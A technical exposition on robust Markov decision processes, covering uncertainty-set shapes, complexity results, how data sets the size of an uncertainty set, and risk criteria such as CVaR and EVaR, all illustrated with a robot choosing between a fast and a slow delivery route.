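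In the repeated deliveries with γ = 0.9 and a crash rate of up to 5%, the robust value is 60, from always taking the slow route. Starting from zero, the value reaches 59.9 after 61 rounds, within the guaranteed 0.1, and a further round would change it by less than 0.01. Grand-Clément's general formula gives an upper limit of 64 rounds for this case. The bound on the policy is much looser, allowing a shortfall of 1.8, although the algorithm selected the slow route from the first round.

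### Heger's criterion as the largest set

Suppose 𝒫(s, a) contains every probability distribution over the next states that action a can reach from state s. An average is smallest when all the weight is on its smallest value, so the adversary puts probability 1 on the worst next state. The robust Bellman equation then becomes Heger's. Heger's criterion, which ignores probabilities, is therefore equivalent to a robust MDP in which the modeler knows only which next states are possible.

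The value is the same whether the adversary picks one model for the whole process, as in a robust MDP, or the outcome can change each time the process visits the same state, as in the worst run under Heger's criterion. This is because, against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose "actions" are the available probability distributions, and an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at every visit to a given state.

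Widening the set therefore moves us from the expectation criterion to Heger's. On the fast route, the robust value falls from 8.9 when the set contains only the nominal model to −100 when it includes a model in which a crash is certain. A set between these extremes can break ties that Heger's criterion can't, such as the earlier tie in which the slow route has a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. If the set allows each route's crash rate to be up to ten times its nominal value, the fast route has a robust value of −1 and the slow route almost 6.

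However, the result depends on the shape of the set. If each crash rate can be up to five percentage points above its nominal value, the fast route has a worst-case value of 3.4 and the slow route 0.7. The robust policy then takes the fast route, because this set allows the slow route to be nearly as dangerous as the fast one, even though it has almost no recorded risk.

### When the best policy is random

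A state-rectangular set can link the actions within a state, which can make it worthwhile to choose between them at random. Suppose there are two fast roads, A and B, each with a nominal crash rate of 1%. Recent subsidence may have raised their crash rates by up to four percentage points in total, but nobody knows how the increase is split between them. The slow route is still worth 6.

| Policy | Worst model | Guaranteed average |
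|---|---|---|
| Always road A | 5% on A, 1% on B | 4.5 |
| Always road B | 1% on A, 5% on B | 4.5 |
| Always the slow route | any | 6 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | any division of the four points | 6.7 |

A robot that tosses a coin to choose its route faces an average crash rate of at most 3%, however the adversary divides the increase between the roads. No fixed choice of route does as well. If the set were state-action rectangular and allowed up to 5% on both roads at once, the coin toss would guarantee only 4.5 and the robot would take the slow route. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, say that limiting the adversary as in the first case typically leads to policies that perform better, for instance when the set comes from data.

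The Bellman equation now has to consider mixtures of actions:

V(s) = max over x of min over p in 𝒫(s) of Σ x(a) · Σ p(s′ | a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

Here x(a) is the probability of taking action a, the first sum is over actions, and the second is over next states. If the set is closed, convex and state-rectangular, this equation gives an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The policy needs to mix at most k + 1 actions in any state, where k is the number of dimensions in which the transition probabilities from that state can vary.

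Random policies have practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément gives the example of a doctor, who would find it hard to explain why two patients in the same condition received different treatments. The optimal probabilities can also be irrational. In one example with two states and two actions, the optimal probability of the first action is √3 − 1, or about 73.2%, so an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate the policy.

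### A game against an adversary

We can treat a robust MDP as a two-player zero-sum game between the decision maker and an adversary. With a state-action rectangular set, the decision maker chooses an action, the adversary sees it and chooses a distribution from 𝒫(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution. With a state-rectangular set, both players choose at the same time, so the decision maker may need to randomize. Satia and Lave had already noticed the resemblance to Shapley's stochastic games.

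It doesn't matter here whether the decision maker or the adversary commits first. The best return a policy can guarantee equals the lowest return the adversary can hold the decision maker to by announcing a model in advance. This is true of every closed state-action rectangular set and every closed, convex state-rectangular set. In the example with two fast roads, the adversary does best by announcing 3% on each road, which again gives 6.7.

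Knowing this worst model is not enough to find the robust policy. At 3% on each road, always taking road A and tossing a coin both earn 6.7, but always taking road A guarantees only 4.5. An engineer who runs ordinary value iteration on the worst model could therefore get a policy that is not robust. With a state-action rectangular set, this can't happen if the worst model P* attains the minimum for every action, because any policy that is optimal for P* is then also robust.

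So far the true model has been unknown but fixed. With a state-action rectangular set, an adversary who can change the model at every step can do no more harm to the worst-case value, and a policy that learns about a fixed model can't guarantee a better one. The guarantee for π* came from an argument about one step at a time, so it still holds if the adversary makes a new choice from 𝒫(s, a) at every step. Learning can't improve the guarantee because the true model may be P*, under which no policy does better than V. Both results also hold for closed convex state-rectangular sets.

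When the set of models is not convex, a policy with memory can guarantee more than any policy without it, as one of Grand-Clément's examples shows. A robot leaves its depot to look for a parcel in one of two lockers and comes back on the next step, earning 1 if it found one. The set contains only two models, one with the parcels always in the left locker and one with them always in the right. Tossing a coin on every trip finds a parcel half the time, which is worth 2.37 at γ = 0.9, and no policy without memory guarantees more. A robot that tosses a coin only on the first trip and remembers which locker had the parcel can go to that locker on every later trip, which is worth 4.29 in total.

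If the adversary can move the parcels between trips, memory doesn't help and the guarantee falls back to 2.37. It also falls to 2.37 if we make the set convex by adding models in which each parcel is in the left locker with some fixed probability, because the robot has nothing to learn when that probability is one half.

Changing models over time can also do extra harm when the set of models is not rectangular. Grand-Clément describes a process with two states that gives a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same. The set contains a model that always moves the process to the first state, a model that always moves it to the second, and every mixture of the two. Any fixed model gives a return of at least about 5 at γ = 0.9. An adversary who alternates between the first two models can make the process switch states at every step, which reduces the return to zero.

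I find it the strangest feature of the standard theory that the robust policy does not learn from experience. A real road's crash rate stays roughly the same from day to day, so a robot that had made 10,000 trips could estimate it well. The robust policy does not use this information, because it already guarantees the best possible worst-case average over the original set of models. To benefit from experience, the designer has to shrink the set as data comes in and solve the problem again.

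### How fast a computer can solve it

Robust value iteration gives approximate values, and it slows down as the discount factor approaches 1. Robust policy iteration can find exact values. It computes the worst-case value of the current policy, switches to a better action in each state that has one, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

Yinyu Ye showed in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. This means the number of arithmetic operations grows no faster than some power of the number of states and actions, however many digits the input numbers have. Hansen and colleagues extended the result in 2013 to games in which the players take turns. Asadi and colleagues have since proved it for robust MDPs with state-action rectangular L∞ uncertainty sets, again with a fixed discount factor.

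Asadi and colleagues explain why a polynomial bound doesn't follow from the work on games, contrary to what Behzadian and colleagues said in 2021. The known translation into a game gives the adversary a separate action for each corner of the uncertainty set. With 20 possible next states, the L∞ set for a single action can have 184,756 corners.

Their own proof tracks how much probability the adversary still has to move before reaching the best response. One step needs a bound on how many positions the leading binary digit can take when we add and subtract numbers from a fixed list. Shortly after they proved a version of this bound, Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger one, which they include in the paper.

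Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, covers sets defined by any list of linear inequalities, a wider class that includes interval, L1 and L∞ sets. If the set is state-action rectangular, a single linear program of moderate size gives the worst-case value of a fixed policy, so policy iteration runs in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed. With 20 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 300,000 rounds, far more than expected in practice but far fewer than the 10²⁰ policies. The result is not strongly polynomial, because nobody knows a strongly polynomial method for linear programs in general.

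The known complexity bounds are weaker when the discount factor is part of the input and can be arbitrarily close to 1. Pérez asks whether some policy guarantees at least a given value. For state-action rectangular sets this question is in NP, because we can check a proposed policy quickly. For state-rectangular sets the known upper bound is PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but possibly only in a very long time. The proof of this bound uses the logic of real numbers, because the best policy may involve irrational probabilities.

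Pérez also shows that a polynomial-time method for the question would solve parity games, a family of two-player games on graphs. Whether these games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open problem. The proof uses robust MDPs in which the adversary may choose any possible next state, which is Heger's case. So when γ can be arbitrarily close to 1, solving the worst-outcome problem exactly is at least as hard as solving parity games, even though its Bellman equation looks simpler than the ordinary one.

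For state-rectangular sets, the practical obstacle is the Bellman step, which requires solving a small game in every state in every round. Ho and colleagues speed this up for sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget for deviations from the nominal model. We can guess a value t and calculate, separately for each action, how much of the budget the adversary would need to push that action's average down to t. We then add up these amounts. If the total is within the budget, the adversary can keep the decision maker from getting more than t, and we try a lower value.

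Lowering the averages for both fast roads to 6.7 requires adding two percentage points to each road's crash rate, which uses the entire budget of four points. The slow route's average is already below 6.7, so it needs no change.

Ho and colleagues give algorithms of this kind for sets based on the 1-norm, the 2-norm and divergences such as Kullback–Leibler. They report that these algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. For weighted 1-norm sets, the running time grows one order of magnitude more slowly than that of a specialized method from 2018. Derman and colleagues' 2021 approach is also almost as fast as solving an ordinary MDP, but it gains speed by letting the adversary use "probabilities" that are negative or don't sum to one. Ho and colleagues point out that the resulting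 policies can be too conservative, since they guard against models that could not exist.

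## Choosing the uncertainty set: what is guaranteed and at what cost

In the two-route example, the robust choice depended on u, the highest crash rate the modeler was willing to consider. The modeler can use data to set u. The usual method is to estimate the transition probabilities, choose a distance for comparing other models with the estimate, and set a radius within which a model counts as plausible.

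### A radius from data

For each state and action, the estimate is the share of trials that led to each next state. With n trials and S possible next states, the standard radius for an L1 set is

√( (2/n) · ln((2^S − 2)/δ) )

where δ is the probability of error that the modeler accepts, such as 0.05.

The formula comes from a bound that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. The L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions is twice the largest amount by which the estimated probability of any group of next states exceeds its true probability. There are 2^S − 2 such groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of overestimating the probability of one particular group by at least half the radius is at most exp(−n · radius²/2). Multiplying this bound by the number of groups, setting the result equal to δ and solving for the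 radius gives the formula.

The fast route has two outcomes, so at δ = 0.05 the logarithm is ln 40, or about 3.69. The adversary can add half the radius to the crash rate. If 1% of trials end in a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate falls below the break-even rate of 3.6% only after about 2,650 trials. Until then, the robot takes the slow route.

The exact binomial interval, which uses the binomial distribution itself, needs far fewer trials. Two crashes in 200 trials give an upper limit of 3.57%, which is already low enough.

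| Trials, 1% crashing | Highest crash rate, L1 | Fast route's robust value | Highest crash rate, exact | Fast route's robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.6% | −6.0 | 5.4% | 4.0 |
| 200 | 10.6% | −1.7 | 3.6% | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 4.2 | 1.8% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 7.4 | 1.2% | 8.7 |

The L1 radius is so wide because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every probability, including 50%, where observed frequencies vary most. At 1% they vary about a fifth as much. Both methods assume the number of trials was fixed in advance. An engineer who recalculates after every trip and stops as soon as the fast route looks good has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

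A Kullback–Leibler set adapts better to rare events. It contains every model p for which KL(p̂ ‖ p) is at most some radius, where p̂ is the estimate. With two outcomes, Chernoff's bound justifies a radius of ln(2/δ)/n, and the fast route then needs only about 270 trials. After 100 safe trips, the set still includes crash rates of up to 3.6%, but if the two arguments were reversed, as in the identity for entropic risk, it would contain only a crash rate of zero.

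L1 sets remain popular partly because their flat sides make the worst case faster to compute. Petrik and Russell (2019) write in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that likelihood-based sets, which include this Kullback–Leibler set, generally require complex modeling and lack finite-sample guarantees.

Unlike the previous two distances, the Wasserstein distance takes account of how similar two next states are. In its simplest form, it is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. For a robot on a grid, shifting 10% of the probability by one cell gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, while shifting it by ten cells gives 1. The L1 distance is 0.2 in both cases. A Wasserstein set therefore suits errors such as a slightly miscalibrated wheel, provided the designer can specify how far apart any two states are.

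Some modelers instead use an uncertainty set of probability distributions over models, with a new model drawn at every step. Grand-Clément shows that if the draws in different states are independent, only the average transition probabilities affect the expected return. The problem then reduces to an ordinary robust MDP over the set of possible averages, as long as that set is closed and convex.

### Why the robust value is a lower bound

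A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return over the uncertainty set. If the set contains the true model P*, the robust value of any policy is at most its expected return under P*, because the minimum includes P*. So if the set contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust value is a lower bound on true performance with at least that probability.

Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that this proof needs no rectangularity and no particular way of building the set. The bound also holds for all policies at once, so it remains valid when the designer uses the same data to choose the policy. The nominal model's estimate has no such guarantee, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

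The probability can mean two things. With the L1 radius, the true model is fixed and the data are random, so if many teams each ran their own test, at most a share δ would get a set that misses the true model. In the Bayesian version, the data are fixed and the probability describes what the modeler should believe about the model after seeing the data. Petrik and Russell's Bayesian method samples models from that belief and takes the smallest radius that covers the required share of them. A good prior can make this radius much smaller than the one from the L1 formula.

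Either way, the designer can check the bound before deploying the policy. If the bound is too low, the designer can collect more data or keep the policy already in use.

### Many states and actions

So far the set has covered one action in one state. A guarantee for the whole process requires every estimate to be within its radius at the same time. If the estimate for each of 200 state-action pairs has a 5% chance of being outside its radius, we would expect about ten to be outside.

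The standard remedy is a union bound. The probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so we allow each pair a failure probability of δ/200. Dividing δ by 200 adds ln 200, about 5.3, to the logarithm. If the fast route were one of 200 such pairs, the robot would need about 6,470 trials instead of 2,650.

The number of next states has a larger effect on how much data is needed. The term 2^S contributes about 0.69S to the logarithm, so the number of trials needed for each state-action pair grows in proportion to S. The number of pairs also grows with S, so Petrik and Russell say that the total amount of data must grow about quadratically with S. With 20 states, each reachable from every other, and 10 actions, an L1 radius of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 4,430 trials per pair, or 886,000 in all.

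Petrik and Russell also derive a radius for the case where we know in advance how the states rank by value. Then the only groups that matter are "the best state", "the best two states" and so on, which reduces the number of groups from 2^S to S. In the example with 20 states, this roughly halves the data needed.

### Fitting the set to the decision

The known ranking works because the guarantee doesn't require the set to contain the true model. The guarantee holds if, for each action the policy takes, the worst average robust value of the next state over the set is no higher than the average under the true model. Errors that don't lower the return are therefore harmless. On the fast route, for instance, only a true crash rate above those in the set can break the guarantee. If we allow the whole 5% chance of error on that side, the number of trials needed drops from 2,650 to about 2,150.

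In general, the problem is circular because the harmful directions depend on the robust values, which depend on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm starts with a set that is safe for one guess at the values. It then repeatedly solves the robust MDP, adds the new values to its list of guesses, and enlarges the set, until the set is safe for the values computed from it.

Behzadian and colleagues change the shape of the set instead. They measure its span, the difference between the highest and lowest average next-state value that it allows for an action. The robust guarantee falls short of the best one possible at the same confidence by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ. Their algorithm first solves the nominal model, then uses its values to guess which errors would matter most, and weights the distance so that the set is narrow in those directions.

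In one example, an action leads to three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the modeler believes their probabilities are about 48%, 48% and 4%. An ordinary uncertainty set at 80% confidence guarantees a return of −0.06, while a reshaped set of about the same volume guarantees 0.16. Moving probability between the first two states doesn't change the expected return, so the reshaped set can allow more variation between them and less in the probability of the third. The best possible guarantee in this example is about 0.153, so 0.16 is slightly too high, perhaps because the coverage check used random samples. Even so, the reshaped set removes nearly all of the unnecessary caution.

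Finding the best possible guarantee exactly is NP-hard, and this is the main reason for approximating it with a robust MDP.

### When everything goes wrong at once

Rectangularity is a further source of caution, because it lets the adversary choose the worst probabilities everywhere at the same time.

Suppose the fast route has ten stretches of road. Each has an estimated crash rate of 0.1%, but the data are consistent with a rate as high as 0.5%. A run that passes all ten returns 10 and a crash returns −100, as before. At the estimated rates, the route is worth 8.9. With all ten rates at their upper limits, it is worth 4.6, and the robot takes the slow route.

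Whether this is too cautious depends on where the errors come from. The worst case is realistic if bad weather makes all ten stretches dangerous together. But if each estimate came from a separate test, the errors are independent. Each true rate then has about a 2.5% chance of lying above its 95% interval, and the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 10¹⁶.

A budgeted set gives each state-action pair its own set of possible deviations from the nominal model, but at most k pairs can deviate. "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, uses this model. With k = 2, the ten-stretch route is worth 8.0, and the robot takes it for every k up to 6.

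The budget links the states, so the ordinary robust Bellman equation no longer applies and computation becomes much harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, recall that computing the worst case of even a fixed policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain. When only the rewards are uncertain, the best randomized policy can be found quickly.

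As in the example with two fast roads, random policies can guarantee more than deterministic ones, and here the factor is sometimes arbitrarily large. But random policies are often impractical, so Wu and colleagues study how hard it is to find the best deterministic policy. This problem is NP-hard even with two steps and a single uncertain reward, though in that case a fast algorithm can guarantee about a fifth of the best possible value. With uncertain transition probabilities and a budget of two, it is NP-hard to tell whether any deterministic policy guarantees a return above zero. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum.

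The problem becomes tractable again if the adversary uses its budget of deviations as the process unfolds and the decision maker can see how many are left. We can then add the number of past deviations to the state and solve a robust Bellman equation on k + 1 copies of the original states. Grand-Clément objects that observing the deviations is a strong assumption. For example, if a robot crosses a stretch safely, that gives very little evidence about whether its crash rate was 0.1% or 0.5% that day.

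### Factor sets and a test on drug dosage

States can also be linked through shared causes. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, assume that every transition distribution is a mixture of the same r distributions, called factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ u(i | s, a) · wᵢ(s′)

The weights u are known, and the adversary chooses each factor wᵢ from its own set. The resulting uncertainty set is called r-rectangular. In medicine, a factor might represent a genetic trait that affects how patients deteriorate from several states of health.

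They tested the idea on a simulated treatment problem with five states of health and death as a sixth. At each step a doctor prescribes a low, medium or high dose, with rewards of 10, 8 and 6 while the patient is alive, so stronger treatment costs more. The discount factor is 0.95, and the return of the nominal policy under the nominal model is scaled to 100. They compared a factor set with a state-rectangular set. In both, no probability could move by more than a limit τ, and there was also a cap on the total change. At τ = 0.09 the results were:

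| Policy | Nominal return | Worst case, state-rectangular set | Worst case, factor set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 31.51 | 35.63 |
| Robust to the state-rectangular set | 89.56 | 38.69 | not reported |
| Robust to the factor set | 92.92 | not reported | 36.56 |

In the worst case, model error reduces the nominal policy's return by about two thirds, and robust planning recovers only a little of that loss. Using the state-rectangular set lowers the doctor's return by 10.4 points under the nominal model and raises it by 7.2 in the worst case. The factor set lowers the nominal return by 7.1 points, so it is less conservative in that respect, as Goyal and Grand-Clement present it. But it raises the worst-case return by only 0.9 points, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who cares about the worst case.

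They also drew 10,000 random models within τ = 0.09 of the nominal one. When the errors were independent, the factor policy averaged 73.8 and the state-rectangular policy 64.9. These figures leave out the nominal policy, but at τ = 0.05 the factor policy had the same nominal return and worst case as the nominal policy, so the two were probably identical. At that τ, the factor policy averaged 82.1 and the state-rectangular policy 74.5. Protection against the worst model thus seems to have also lowered the average under typical errors, by about 7.5 points.

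In a second test, on when to repair a deteriorating machine, the factor policy was the same as the nominal policy at every τ. The state-rectangular policy at τ = 0.09 raised the worst-case return from 85.5 to 86.6 but lowered the nominal return by 2.2 points.

Later work casts doubt on whether linking the states through factors reduces caution. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if rewards do not depend on the next state, a closed factor set gives every policy the same worst case as the smallest state-action rectangular set containing it. The adversary does the most harm by making each factor favor next states with low values. Those values are the same wherever the process came from, so the most harmful version of a factor in one state is also the most harmful in every other. Letting the adversary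 choose separately in each state therefore makes the worst case no worse. The factor set's milder worst cases in the dosage test must come from the probabilities it allows within each state, and a suitable rectangular set would have given the same results.

If rewards do depend on the next state, the links can matter, but Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case is then NP-hard even with a single factor, and that the best policy may need memory. In one two-state example with γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees −3.33, while a policy that remembers one early transition guarantees at least −2.66.

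### A short list of models

The modeler can also list the plausible models. *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2026) gives each state-action pair a finite set of candidate distributions, which might come from different estimation methods, stress scenarios or expert opinions. The worst case is then the lowest of a few averages, one for each candidate.

Their version of Q-learning needs a simulator for each candidate. Each update uses the candidate that currently looks worst for the action taken, and the table converges with probability 1 to the robust Q-values. They split the error after finitely many updates into two parts, one from learning and one from estimating the candidates. The second part disappears if the candidates are known exactly. Finite sets can approximate a Wasserstein set as closely as desired, so the algorithm can handle Wasserstein sets too.

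Sester and Decker compare finite and Wasserstein sets on a game in which an agent bets on tosses of a coin that may be fair or moderately biased. An agent trained on one model can lose steadily if another is true. A Wasserstein set protects against this but, they argue, makes the agent too cautious because it includes many intermediate distributions that nobody intended. They report that the finite set led to qualitatively different policies, which could outperform both the ordinary and the Wasserstein policies when only a few models were plausible.

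Adding mixtures of the candidate distributions to a finite uncertainty set does not lower the guaranteed return, because the average return from an action is linear in the probabilities. A Wasserstein set is therefore more cautious only where it extends beyond the candidates and their mixtures. Suppose a bet wins or loses 1, and the coin lands heads with probability 50% or 60%. Betting on heads guarantees an average of at least 0, and adding every probability between 50% and 60% leaves that guarantee unchanged. But a Wasserstein set centered on the fair coin and wide enough to include 60% also includes 40%, at which the same bet loses 0.2 on average. The finite set has the advantage that it need not be symmetric around the fair coin, and an interval from 50% to 60% has the same advantage.

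The same argument extends the finite set's guarantee to every mixture of the candidates. A concentration bound limits the probability δ that a set built from data misses the true model. A hand-picked list has no such bound, so its guarantee is only as reliable as the judgment of whoever chose the scenarios.

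## Criteria between the average and the worst case

Shrinking the uncertainty set is one way to make a policy less cautious. Other approaches require a minimum return, give less weight to some of the worst outcomes, change the learning rule, or average over models. All of them balance average return against protection from bad outcomes.

### The mean/worst-case frontier

Suppose the robot in the two-route example makes two deliveries without discounting, and its owner replaces it after a crash. Four of its possible policies are:

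| First trip | Second trip | Average | Worst case | Chance of any crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Fast | Fast if the first trip was safe, slow after a crash | 17.77 | −94 | 1.99% |
| Fast | Fast | 17.80 | −200 | 1.99% |
| Fast | Slow if the first trip was safe, fast after a crash | 14.93 | −200 | 1% |

Coraluppi and Marcus borrow terms from portfolio theory to compare such policies. One policy dominates another if its average and worst case are both at least as good and at least one of them is better. A policy is efficient if no other policy dominates it, and the efficient policies form the frontier. Here the frontier consists of the policies in the first three rows. The policy in the second row dominates the one in the fourth because both its average and its worst case are better.

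A policy that picks at random between two policies with different results is never efficient. Its worst case is the lower of their two worst cases, and its average lies between their averages, so one of the two always dominates it. The frontier is therefore a set of separate points. For a single delivery, it has only two points: the slow route (average 6, worst case 6) and the fast route (average 8.9, worst case −100). Compromise criteria can differ only in when the choice switches from one route to the other.

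### A floor under the worst case

Coraluppi and Marcus's mixed objective maximizes the average return among policies whose worst case is no lower than a chosen floor. With a floor of −100, the robot follows the policy in the second row of the table. Compared with taking the fast route twice, this policy lowers the average return by 0.03 and raises the worst case from −200 to −94. If the floor is above −94 but no higher than 12, the robot takes the slow route twice.

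The mixed objective selects only efficient policies, and it can select any of them if the designer sets the floor at that policy's worst case. Lowering the floor never lowers the average. Under entropic risk, however, a higher θ can make both the average and the worst case slightly worse, as in Coraluppi and Marcus's one-step example. In that example, the mixed objective selects the coin toss if the floor is −2 or lower and the certain loss of 1.02 if the floor is higher, so it never selects the near-certain action.

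A policy that must keep the total above a floor needs memory, because the right action depends on the running total as well as the state. Before its second delivery, the robot stands at the same depot whether or not it has crashed. If the first trip was safe, its total is 10, and a crash would lower it to −90, which is still above the floor of −100. If it crashed on the first trip, its total is already −100, and another crash would break the floor.

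If the decision maker can't observe the state, it needs a larger summary of the past, which control theorists call an information state. Coraluppi and Marcus use one with two parts. The first is the probability of being in each state, which is needed for the average. The second records, for each state the system might be in, the worst total that could have led there. The number of possible values of the second part can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Coraluppi and Marcus call the growth polynomial, but their formula multiplies the count at every step by the number of actions times the number of observations. With two actions and two observations, the count grows by a factor of about a million in ten steps.

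For infinite-horizon discounted processes, the policy follows a plan for a long but finite period and acts arbitrarily afterwards. It can fall slightly below the floor as a result, so a designer who needs a strict floor has to plan for a slightly higher one.

The floor also shares the main weakness of Heger's criterion. If the slow route had a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, every policy for the two deliveries would have a worst case of −200, so no policy could meet a higher floor.

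### Ignoring the tail or averaging it

Heger's α-value removes this weakness by ignoring sufficiently rare returns. It is the highest value m for which the chance of a return below m is less than α, and is essentially the same as value at risk in finance.

In the two-route example, any α above 0.01 gives the fast route a value of 10, as if it never crashed. The size of the loss has no effect, so the value would still be 10 if a crash meant a loss of a million. With α = 0.05, the criterion would rank a route that returns 10.1 and crashes 4% of the time above one that returns 10 and crashes 1% of the time. The right α also depends on the length of the run. With α = 0.015, the risk of a crash doesn't affect the value of one fast trip, but it does affect the value of two, because the chance of at least one crash is then 1.99%.

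Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst fraction α of outcomes instead of discarding them. We can compute it as

CVaR(R) = max over b of { b − E[ max(b − R, 0) ] / α }

The expectation is the average shortfall of the return below a target b. The best target is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α. For the fast route, this target is 10 whenever α is above 0.01. The average shortfall is then 0.01 × 110 = 1.1, so the CVaR is 10 − 1.1/α. The slow route is better until α exceeds 1.1/4 = 0.275.

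*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses a third measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR). EVaR is the highest value of U(R, θ) + ln(α)/θ over all positive θ, where U is entropic risk. Entropic risk penalizes an adversary for moving away from the nominal model, while EVaR lets the adversary move without penalty up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln(1/α).

| α | α-value, fast route | CVaR, fast route | EVaR, fast route | Slow route |
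|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −12 | −74 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −1 | −61 | 6 |
| 0.275 | 10 | 6 | −37 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.8 | −20 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 6 |

At the same α, EVaR is never above CVaR, and here the difference is large. Under EVaR the slow route is better until α exceeds about 0.979. A designer used to CVaR therefore can't carry a familiar risk level over to EVaR unchanged.

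CVaR can also select a policy that is off the mean/worst-case frontier. For the two deliveries with α = 0.275, the CVaRs of the four policies in the first table are 12.0, 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1. The last policy has the highest CVaR, although the second policy dominates it. A run with a crash is already in the worst 27.5% whatever happens next, and CVaR counts only the average within that group, so the robot takes the fast route after a crash. This policy also halves the chance of any crash, from 1.99% to 1%, which many owners would value. But an owner who could survive one crash and not two should prefer a floor.

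### CVaR as protection against model error

CVaR handles chance under a known model, and Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that it also protects against errors in the model. Translated into rewards, their result is that a policy's CVaR at level α equals its lowest average return when an adversary may change the transition probabilities at every step, provided that no complete run becomes more than 1/α times as likely as under the original model. In general, the adversary has to take account of the run so far, not just the current state.

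At α = 0.275 the allowed factor is about 3.6, so the adversary can raise the crash rate on the fast route from 1% to 3.6%. This is the break-even rate, so the two routes tie. At α = 0.2 the adversary can raise the rate to 5%, and the CVaR is 4.5, the same as the robust value with an upper limit of 5%.

CVaR limits how much the adversary can raise probabilities over the whole run, while a rectangular uncertainty set limits each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires two separate faults, each with a 1% chance. If a rectangular set lets the adversary quadruple each probability, the chance of disaster rises from 0.01% to 0.16%. With a CVaR limit of four on the whole run, it rises only to 0.04%, because the adversary must split that factor between the two steps. Chow and colleagues describe this as a budget under which the worst cannot happen at every step.

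The guarantee covers only what the nominal model considers possible. Multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

### Why CVaR resists dynamic programming

One method uses the formula with the target b. For a fixed b, minimizing the average shortfall is an ordinary decision problem once the state includes how much of the target remains. In the two-delivery example with b = 16, 6 remains after a safe fast trip. The slow route meets this exactly, while the fast route has an average shortfall of 1.06. After a crash, 116 remains. Neither route can meet this, but the average shortfall is 107.1 on the fast route and 110 on the slow one. The robot therefore takes the slow route after a safe trip and the fast route after a crash, as in the policy with the highest CVaR. The designer must then repeat the calculation for other values of b and keep the best result.

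Adding the remaining target to the state is correct but takes a lot of computation, because the target can take any value in a wide range. Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. At each step an adversary divides the risk level among the next states, and the decision maker picks the best action for the level that results. Chow and colleagues claimed that one calculation would give the optimal policy for every α, and many later algorithms relied on this claim.

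Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) disproved the claim in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, with a counterexample in which the method overestimates the best achievable CVaR, however finely it divides the range of risk levels. The error comes from swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum. The method does work for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the risk level.

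A variant of the two-route example shows the problem. Suppose the robot is equally likely to receive a local job that always returns 8 or the usual delivery, for which it can choose either route, and α = 0.5. If it plans to use the slow route, the worst half of its runs are the deliveries, and the CVaR is 6. If it plans to use the fast route, the worst half are the crashes and most of the local jobs, and the CVaR is 6.92, which is the best any policy can do. In the risk-level method, however, the adversary divides the risk before the robot commits to a route. The adversary's best division gives the delivery a risk level of 0.275, at which both routes have the same CVaR, and the calculated value is 7.45. This division isn't the worst case for either route, and because the routes tie, the method may return the slow one.

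Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, identified exactly when the dual decomposition gives the wrong value for a policy. The error can occur when the policy's actions depend on the risk level. In some state, the policy's true worst fraction of runs can imply one risk level, while the policy takes its action there only at a different level. No assignment of risk levels is then consistent, and the method overestimates the policy's CVaR.

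They also proved that no repair can produce a single policy that is optimal for every α. In their example, the best action in a certain state is different for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but all three lead to a risk level of 0.5 in that state, so one table entry would have to hold three different actions. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

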